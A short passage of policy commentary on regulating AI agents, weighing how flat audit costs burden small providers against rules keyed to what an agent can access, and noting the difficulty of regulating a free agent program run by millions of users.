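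Rules can protect large companies from small rivals. If an annual audit costs $2 million, it adds 20 cents per user for a provider with ten million users and $40 per user for one with 50,000. The small provider may have the more restrained agent, but customers can't switch to it if the audit puts it out of business. Regulators could exempt small companies, but those are also the least able to pay for a disaster.

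Rules could depend instead on what an agent can access. A ten-person company whose agent moves money would then need insurance, while a large one whose agent only drafts text would not. Even these rules would be hard to apply to a free program such as OpenClaw. A regulator could charge the people who run it, but there are millions of them, and most know as little as their victims about what the agent did overnight.
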